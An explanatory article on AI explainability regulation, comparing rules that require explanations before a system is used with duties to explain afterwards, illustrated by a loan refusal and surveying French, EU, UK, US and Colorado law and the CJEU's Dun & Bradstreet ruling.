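# Must an AI system be explainable before it is used, or only afterwards?

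## What is the difference between explaining a system before use and after a decision?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or support decisions about people, and many of these systems are hard for anyone to follow. Lawmakers and regulators have responded with rules on explainability. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, describes explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Some rules bar a system from use until someone can explain its outputs, while others allow its use but require an explanation after the decision. A duty to explain afterwards can still amount to a ban on systems that nobody can explain, so the distinction is not always clear.

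### One loan refusal, made in two ways

Suppose a 40-year-old applies for a loan. She uses 90% of her credit-card limits and has eight open credit lines and loans, no mortgage and no record of late payment.

One lender uses a scorecard, a short list of points that a clerk can add up by hand. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) derived a five-line scorecard from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to illustrate their method.

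| Line on the card | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving credit limits in use | 1 for each 10%, rounded | 9 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 | 1 |
| Any past delinquency | +9 | 0 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 | 0 |
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 |

Chi and Birbil put the risk of serious delinquency within two years at 14.0% for borrowers with 10 to 14 points and 2.8% for those with 9 or fewer. Using their card, a lender that tolerates a risk of up to 10% would flag anyone with 10 points or more, perhaps for further review. If the lender instead refuses an applicant, it can show her the whole card. She can check every line and see that if she had been using 80% of her limits, she would have scored 9 points and received the loan. The card is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

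Another lender uses a boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, built one from more than 500 features in credit-bureau data on over 200,000 borrowers. If this lender refuses the same applicant, it can give her the score, the cut-off, the value of every input and even a printout of all the trees. Neither she nor the lender's staff would know why she got that score, because one input can appear in many trees and its effect in each depends on the other inputs. The lender can run a separate program that produces a short account of the score, or rerun the model with altered inputs until the answer changes. It then has to check whether the account is right.

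The boosted-tree model is a black box, meaning a model whose calculation is too complex or too secret for a person to follow. Even a simple model can be a black box if it is kept secret. If a lender keeps its five-line scorecard confidential, the scorecard is a black box to applicants, even though the lender's staff can calculate a score in seconds.

### Four questions that separate the two regimes

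An explanation gate is a rule that forbids the use of a system unless someone can explain its outputs to a stated standard. An after-the-fact duty lets an organisation use the system but requires an explanation after a decision or when an auditor asks for one. The two rules differ in when the explanation is due, who receives it, what standard it must meet and what happens if it fails.

Under a gate, a lender must provide the explanation before anyone applies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. A specific decision can't be explained before it is made, though they allow an exception for simple models that the provider fully discloses, since people can then predict the reasoning in their own case. The scorecard lender could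 therefore satisfy both a gate and a later duty by publishing its card. To pass the gate, the other lender would have to show that it has a reliable method for explaining future decisions.

The timing of an explanation partly determines who receives it. Before use, the reader is usually a regulator or the deployer, the organisation that will use the system to make or support decisions. After a decision, it is usually the person affected or an auditor. Professional users such as loan officers and doctors fall in between. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) notes that they need an explanation quickly, before they accept or reject an output, while a person contesting a decision has more time to study one. An explanation on a doctor's screen comes before the doctor's decision but after the hospital has put the system into use. A rule requiring that explanation sets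 a condition for using the system only if it bars the hospital from using the system without it.

The standard for explanations varies widely from rule to rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. Other rules require accurate reasons. A lender can check that a letter explaining its decision is clear just by reading it, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with the model.

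If a system must be explained before use, an inadequate explanation keeps it out of use. This disadvantages the developer and the deployer, along with anyone the system would have served better than the alternative. If the explanation is required only after a decision, the applicant has already been refused by the time it proves inadequate. A penalty or a fresh decision may follow, but only if someone notices the problem. A wrong explanation is much harder to notice than a missing one, since the applicant has little else to go by.

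### How a duty to explain becomes a gate

Suppose the law requires a lender to give accurate, specific reasons for every refusal, but nobody can extract accurate reasons from the lender's model. The lender then breaks the law each time it relies on that model to refuse someone. Although no rule requires approval before use or forbids any type of model, the lender cannot lawfully use this one to refuse people. This is an implied gate, meaning an after-the-fact duty that no unexplainable system could meet.

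In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that they may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their credit decisions. The CFPB withdrew that circular and dozens of other guidance documents in May 2025, saying the withdrawals were not necessarily final (Federal Register, 2025). Lenders still had a duty under the statute to give reasons.

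The argument depends on the word "accurate". If a lender's reasons only had to be believable, it could attach one to the output of any model, and the duty would not rule out any models. The duty also only implies a requirement before use, and no inspector checks that lenders meet it. Each lender judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough, and two lenders with the same model may judge differently. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, would make the requirement explicit. He holds that a right to explanation is workable only with interpretable models, and proposes that the law limit fully automated decisions to them.

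### Two meanings of "post hoc"

In machine learning, a post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces for a model's output after the model has been trained. Elsewhere, "post hoc" often means that the explanation comes after the decision. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, uses "post hoc" for explanations that follow a completed process and "ex-ante" for those that help to validate a model before deployment. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) conflates the two meanings of "post hoc" when it describes post hoc techniques as helping to explain black-box models' behaviour after a decision.

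Lawyers and computer scientists also mean different things by explainability. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that for computer scientists the term concerns the internal logic of an algorithm, while for lawyers it covers both telling people beforehand that an algorithm will be involved and giving reasons afterwards for the specific decision. Even within software engineering, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger found no universally applicable definition of an explainable system, so they proposed one in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026).

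The confusion matters because it obscures the fact that interpretable models can meet duties to explain after a decision, and post hoc methods can meet requirements that apply before use. The scorecard lender can send its explanation weeks after the refusal without any post hoc method. The boosted-tree lender can test a post hoc method before it opens for business. After training the model, it runs the method on past applications left out of the training and checks whether the score moves as the explanations imply when the inputs change. A regulator could set a pass mark for that test. The CFPB likewise warned in its circular that post hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

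Blattner and colleagues describe a regime of this kind, though their labels obscure it. They contrast "ex-ante restrictions", which confine lenders to simple models, with "ex-post explanations", which the regulator uses to limit which complex model a lender may choose. These explanations come after training but still help determine whether the lender may use a model.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and faithfulness

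A feature attribution estimates how much each input raised or lowered an output. On the scorecard, the points show this directly, with nine from card balances and one from the number of credit lines. For the boosted-tree model, the lender needs a post hoc method. One common method, LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's data, records how the score changes and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between her score and a typical score among the inputs.

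Either might give her card balances as the main reason, but what she could infer from that is disputed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that she could infer nothing unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. Without such an assurance, she cannot tell whether a slightly lower balance would help, hurt or make no difference. The argument is about what a reader can safely deduce, not how often attributions mislead people in practice.

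A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving these explanations to people who face automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. The lender can verify a counterfactual without knowing how the model works, by changing one or more inputs, holding the rest constant and running the model again.

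Choosing which counterfactual to give is difficult. On the scorecard, any one of four changes would have turned the refusal into an approval: using 80% of her limits, having seven credit lines, having a mortgage, or being 52. She can pay down a card or close an account, but she cannot change her age, and nobody should advise her to take out a mortgage to qualify for a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell anticipated this problem and recommended offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

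An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader. Suppose the boosted-tree score fell mainly because the applicant had recently opened several accounts, but the lender's letter gives her card balances as the reason. She believes the letter, pays down her cards, applies again and is refused again. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The CFPB's circular cites "age of automobile" as a reason that a lender must disclose if it was a real one, however odd it looks to the applicant.

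The scorecard's explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. Researchers cannot directly observe a black box's reasoning, so they test faithfulness indirectly, and the results can differ across tasks and models. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### What the explanation is for

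A person affected by a decision may want an explanation so they can contest an error or improve their chances next time. A regulator may want one to detect discrimination or check that a system is safe to use. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another, even if it is entirely faithful to how the system works.

Suppose the applicant closed two of her eight credit lines last year, but the lender's file is out of date. Her correct total is 9, so she should have had the loan. If the lender shows her the card with her own figures on it, she can spot the mistake. If it tells her only that she would have qualified at 80% of her limits, this is true and helps her qualify next time, but gives her no reason to check the number of accounts.

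*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more broadly to using post hoc methods for appeals. It argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic. This problem is serious when the dispute is about how the model weighs the facts, but less so when the facts themselves are wrong, because the lender can correct the figure and rerun even the most opaque model. If the model has 500 inputs, though, the applicant needs some guide to which figures to check, and an unfaithful attribution would point her to the wrong ones.

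Discrimination is hard to see from a single refusal. A letter listing everything that added to this applicant's points would include her card balances and credit lines. It would leave out age, although a 52-year-old with identical finances would have got the loan. Anyone who can read the whole scorecard will quickly find the line for age. For a black-box model, the regulator needs a summary across many applicants, and its design matters. In the lending data that Blattner and colleagues used, the approval rate for minority applicants was 4.5 percentage points lower than for everyone else when the lender faced no constraint. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator constrained the model through a general-purpose summary, and almost to zero when the summary focused on differences between groups. Neither summary would explain an individual applicant's refusal.

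Checking a system before use is better for safety, which concerns future decisions. A financial regulator may want to know whether a credit score will stay accurate in a recession, and a hospital whether a diagnostic system will work for patients unlike those in its training data. Explanations of past decisions can give clues, but they come too late for the people in those cases. Explanations after a decision are better for contesting errors, since there is nothing to contest until the lender has decided. A regulator could therefore approve the boosted-tree model on sound evidence about its overall behaviour and leave the applicant with no way to find the two closed accounts. If the lender only had to explain decisions afterwards, the applicant might get an accurate letter and have her file corrected, while nobody compares the thousands of other letters to see who is being refused.

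## Which rules block a system that cannot be explained?

Few rules in force require an AI system to be explainable before it is used. France has one for its public agencies, and European supervisors apply another to the models banks use to calculate their capital. Aviation regulators have drafted a third, and the EU's AI Act will add a broader but weaker one from December 2027. In the United States, bank regulators loosened the nearest equivalent in April 2026.

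### French public agencies

A French public agency that lets an algorithm alone decide someone's case must be able to explain to that person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled it. Parliament set this condition in a 2018 data protection law. Senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation. They argued that some algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so an agency might not know which rules had produced a decision.

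The Council upheld the provision on automated decisions on 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, but interpreted it in a way that met much of the senators' concern. An agency may automate a decision only by applying rules and criteria it has set in advance, and it must keep control of the algorithm as it changes. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision about an individual. An agency also may not decide cases by an algorithm alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. These limits apply to models that are black boxes because they are secret as well as those that are too complex to explain.

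The rule's effect on deep learning is less clear. An agency could train a neural network once, freeze it and validate each new version before release. Such a network does not revise its own rules, so the Council's explicit ban would not block it, but the duty to explain each case in detail might. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had almost the same wording as that duty. Its sponsors wrote that it would prevent agencies from automating decisions with algorithms they could not explain, and gave deep learning as their example. The Council did not mention deep learning or decide whether a post hoc explanation would be detailed enough.

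Each agency judges for itself whether it can explain a system. No regulator checks the explanation before the agency starts using the system, and it is tested only if somebody appeals or sues. Officials who hear an administrative appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone, and a judge may order the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists systems that calculate family allowances, determine unemployment benefit and allocate university places, but gives no example of an agency dropping a system because it could not explain it. Legislation sets out the formula for many benefits and taxes, and staff can work through it by hand, so the rule probably excluded few of agencies' existing systems. The rule also doesn't cover decisions that an official makes with an algorithm's help.

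### Banks' capital models

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. EU law sets the standard requirement using fixed percentages for different types of loan. A bank may use its own models of default risk instead, often to lower the requirement, but only with its supervisor's permission. For the largest banks in the euro area, that supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB). This is a stricter test than the French one because an outside body with its own inspectors must approve the model before the bank can use it.

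The bank must show that it has used broadly compliant rating systems for at least three years and that people independent of the developers have validated the model. Its board, or a board committee, must understand in general terms how the rating systems work. The ECB expects a machine-learning model to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify its complexity, according to the July 2025 revision of its guide to internal models, which explains how it interprets the law. A model that the bank's staff can explain could therefore still fail if a simpler one predicts nearly as well.

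The ECB does use its powers over these models. In 2021 it completed a review of models already in use, with 200 investigations at 65 banks. The corrections it demanded raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines their capital requirement, by about 12%, or €275 billion. Most of those models were conventional statistical ones, so the review does not measure how often applications fail for lack of an explanation.

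The need for approval can also keep models out by discouraging banks from applying, and a count of refusals would miss these models. The European Banking Authority, which drafts technical standards for EU banks, reported in a 2021 discussion paper that banks made little use of machine learning in their capital models, and discussed the difficulty of interpreting the results as one obstacle.

If the ECB refused to approve the boosted-tree model from the loan example, the lender could still use it to accept and refuse applicants, but would have to calculate its required capital another way, in most cases with the fixed percentages. The approval requirement protects depositors and taxpayers from a bank that underestimates its losses. It does much less for the refused applicant, because the lender explains the model only to the ECB.

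### Aircraft and air traffic control

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft before they may enter service. In March 2024 it published a second edition of its guidance on machine learning, which includes explainability objectives for companies seeking approval. The guidance covers systems that assist or team up with a person, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, but does not yet cover more autonomous systems.

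EASA sets separate explainability objectives for different audiences. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need to understand how a model produces its results, and they have time to study it. A pilot needs relevant information in a form and at a time that helps with flying. If a system recommends diverting to a distant airport, the pilot may need to know within seconds that it ruled out the nearest one because of crosswinds. An investigator may later want the recorded inputs and an account of how the model weighed them, which would distract the pilot during the flight.

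The guidance also covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in service. The French Council likewise worried that if a model keeps changing, the version making the decisions is no longer the one somebody checked.

The guidance is not binding by itself, and a company can propose another way to show that its system is safe. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. There is no well-known case of EASA refusing a system because nobody could explain it, but this is weak evidence that the objectives have no effect. Companies discuss their designs with EASA long before a final decision, and a company that expects to fail can change its design or withdraw without a public refusal.

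### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will apply to many more systems. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, the information the system can give to explain its output. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation only after a decision has been made.

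Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider does this check itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need outside assessors. A company selling credit-scoring software would therefore decide for itself whether a bank's staff can interpret the scores. Nobody outside the company has to approve the explanation before the software is sold, but authorities can investigate later and order the company to withdraw it.

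The wording of Article 13 is loose enough for the company to argue that loan officers can interpret a score if they know what it predicts, how accurate it is and for which applicants it is less reliable. The boosted-tree model could meet that standard even if nobody could say why a particular applicant scored badly. On a stricter reading, loan officers would need the reasons for each score. European standards bodies are supposed to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications, but they are late, and the European Union gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

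The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two new starting dates as the regulation. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules were postponed to December 2027.

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
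| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

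Article 13 has therefore not yet stopped any system, and when it does apply, it will not cover many existing ones. The exemption for systems already on the market covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells its credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without meeting the new requirements. Lenders often refit their models to recent data, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities treat refitting as a significant change in design.

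The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15, including Article 13, apply to products for which other EU product law provides equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects. Aircraft were already treated separately. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

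### The House of Lords proposal

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, proposed a much stricter rule in April 2018. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The committee accepted that this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks for some purposes until researchers found a way to explain them.

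The proposal would have covered both public and private organisations, with no exception for systems that performed better than the alternative. But the committee did not define a full and satisfactory explanation or say who would judge one. The boosted-tree lender could have claimed that its post hoc explanations were enough, and a critic could have replied that an approximation of a model is never a full account of it. The government did not adopt the ban in its response that June, and Parliament has never enacted it. UK data protection law relies instead on safeguards around significant automated decisions, such as the right to have a person review them.

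### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

The United States had softer controls on bank models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that a bank's model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. Under the guidance, validators independent of a model's developers were to check whether its design made sense and its predictions were accurate. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

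SR 11-7 set no explicit standard for explanations, but a validator who could not follow a model would struggle to judge whether its design was sound. It was guidance without the force of law, though examiners could criticise banks that ignored it. Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, so there is no public count of the models that banks rejected or abandoned because of the guidance.

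On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation still "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but a bank may use a model before validating it if, for example, it has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

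The agencies also let validators use interpretability measures or compare a model with others when assessing its theoretical basis is impractical. A bank could therefore validate the boosted-tree model by checking its predictions against those of an established model. This could show whether it ranks borrowers well. But two models can agree on most applicants for different reasons, so the comparison alone would not show why the model refused any particular person.

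SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on a user's behalf. The agencies said both were new and changing quickly, and left each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance covers other machine-learning models, including boosted trees. A lender using a conventional statistical model therefore has more detailed guidance on validation than one using a language model, whose calculation is far harder to follow.

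The largest change is in enforcement. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that failing to comply will not result in supervisory criticism. *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, says slightly differently that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in the joint text says that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. SR 26-2 therefore does not protect a bank that cannot give legally required reasons for refusing a loan. But a bank that can meet its legal duties and manage its risks safely no longer has to satisfy an examiner that it followed the guidance on validating or interpreting its models.

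The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 4 November, the OCC then addressed generative and agentic systems in a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US administration's new name for AI in general, so the framework is not limited to exceptionally capable systems.

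In that framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the power a bank gives them and the degree of human oversight, more than by their technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank could consider, along with others such as reversibility and data sensitivity.

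An agent that refuses loans for reasons nobody can explain might therefore fall into a higher risk category. For higher risks, the OCC suggests measures such as less autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation. These are optional, and Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. Explainability is now a factor in choosing controls, and a bank can compensate for a lack of it with other safeguards.

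### The supervisors' case for admitting less explainable models

Banks argue for this kind of flexibility, and so does *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. Many existing rules on model risk address explainability only indirectly, through requirements such as documentation and validation. A complex AI model may fail to meet these requirements even if it predicts losses or detects fraud better than the model it would replace. Blocking it could leave the bank, and sometimes its customers, worse off.

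The institute also doubts that post hoc methods can solve the problem. Their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable, with similar cases explained differently, and there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is good enough. A supervisor who required an explanation for every model might receive plausible ones that did not reflect how the model worked. The institute therefore suggests that supervisors recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance, and accept some less explainable models if banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards such as stronger data governance, closer monitoring and human oversight.

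It is more cautious about capital models, where an error could leave a bank short of money in a crisis. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of risk or loan, or rely on an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the international Basel standards, the floor is 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. The floor would limit the damage from an opaque model that badly underestimated defaults, even if nobody found out why the model was wrong.

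This argument is strongest for risks that supervisors can measure across a portfolio. A bank can compare predicted losses with actual ones and hold extra capital in case the model is wrong. Neither step helps the applicant whose file is out of date. Refusing her barely affects the bank's overall accuracy, and because she never receives the loan, the bank never learns whether she would have repaid it. A human reviewer could catch the mistake, but only if given a reason to check the number of credit lines.

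## Which rules require an explanation only after a decision?

In the European Union, if an automated system refuses someone credit, that person can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A consumer credit directive added a second such right on 20 November 2026, and the AI Act will add a third. In the United States, Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires an explanation after the decision.

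### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

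Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". By that information, her credit was very good, yet the operator had turned her down as too great a risk for €10 a month. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR. The company still sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to disclose.

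An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the mechanism used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

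The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation used, not merely believable. CK had received contradictory information, so the Court said that if the profiling behind the refusal had produced a different result from the one the company sent her, the company had to explain the difference.

The Court held that sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A lender therefore could not comply by printing out all the trees in a boosted-tree model. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could instead accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

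The Court held that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, points out that consumers still have no direct right to the weights a scoring company uses.

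CK therefore has a right to a faithful explanation but only limited means of checking that she has received one. The data protection authority can compare the company's account with its model, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and a judge can do so if she sues. Establishing what the company had to tell her took more than five years from the 2019 judgment, and according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the case itself. Other companies have clearer notice of their obligations, because Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling in March 2025.

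### The dispute over whether the right existed

Lawyers had argued about this right since before the GDPR applied. In 2016, Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision, but not an explanation.

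Wachter and her colleagues also compared Article 15(1)(h) with Articles 13 and 14, which set out what companies must disclose around the time they obtain someone's data. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved". There is usually no decision to explain when a company obtains the data, so Wachter and her colleagues concluded that the phrase meant a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

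For years it was unclear whether Article 22 required individual explanations. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (2021) found that some possible readings made them mandatory and others made them only good practice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concluded that the Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

The Court's reasoning in 2025 was close to that of Selbst and Powles. People have a right to contest an automated decision but cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it, so the information they receive must include an explanation. The Court used recital 71 as support but based the right on Article 15(1)(h), which is binding. The ruling settles that the right exists and covers individual results. It also casts doubt on earlier national rulings, such as one from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. According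 to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), that court required companies to disclose only the general weights they applied across all cases.

The ruling allows that a counterfactual could be enough in a case like CK's but leaves open when it would not be. Because the ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, it also gives no clear right to someone whose case a human official actually decided.

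### What triggers each duty and what follows

| Rule | Trigger | What the company owes | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, a concise explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | Ask for human intervention, contest the decision, complain to the authority or sue |
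| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | On request, a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | Give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on the output of most Annex III systems, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Complain to a market surveillance authority |
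| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced | Within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role | Correct wrong data and ask for human review, where commercially reasonable |

Under the GDPR, a company that only supplies a score may have to explain it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This largely prevents a scoring company and a lender from both avoiding the rule, the first by saying that it only supplies a number and the second by saying that its staff make the decision. The person can then ask for an explanation from the company that has the model. Without this ruling, CK might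 have had to ask a phone operator that had only her score.

A case can still fall outside the GDPR rule if a human makes the decision and the score plays a smaller part. But that human involvement may not be real. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that staff may approve a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else.

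The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. The loan applicant with eight credit lines on file could rely on the directive even if a loan officer made the final decision. CK probably could not, because the directive does not treat an ordinary service contract paid for in instalments as credit. Countries implement the directive through their own laws, so penalties differ between them.

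Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It places the duty to explain on the deployer, which in CK's case would be the phone operator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the article's starting date as 2 December 2027, in line with the postponed rules for high-risk systems. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, which the directive covers. That seems right for loans. But if an employee of the phone operator had treated CK's score as a minor factor, neither the GDPR nor the directive would have given CK a right to an explanation, and Article 86 might.

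### Colorado's duty to describe the system's role

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, employment, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes it as narrower than the state's 2024 AI act, which it replaced before that act was implemented. The 2024 act would have required a company to state its principal reasons for an adverse decision, whereas the new one requires it to describe the decision and the system's part in it.

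A person can also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. This information may not explain why she got a low score. The reviewer who reconsiders her case must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The law does not expressly give the person affected the same information, although she has the strongest reason to check the decision.

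Colorado's act protects trade secrets more than European law does. A company can withhold a secret if it tells the consumer it has done so, and the act does not require it to show the secret to a regulator or judge for a ruling. Consumers cannot sue under the act. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a law firm's summary, says that only the state can enforce it.

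Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, which may include standards for describing a system's role. The state published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply, and asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

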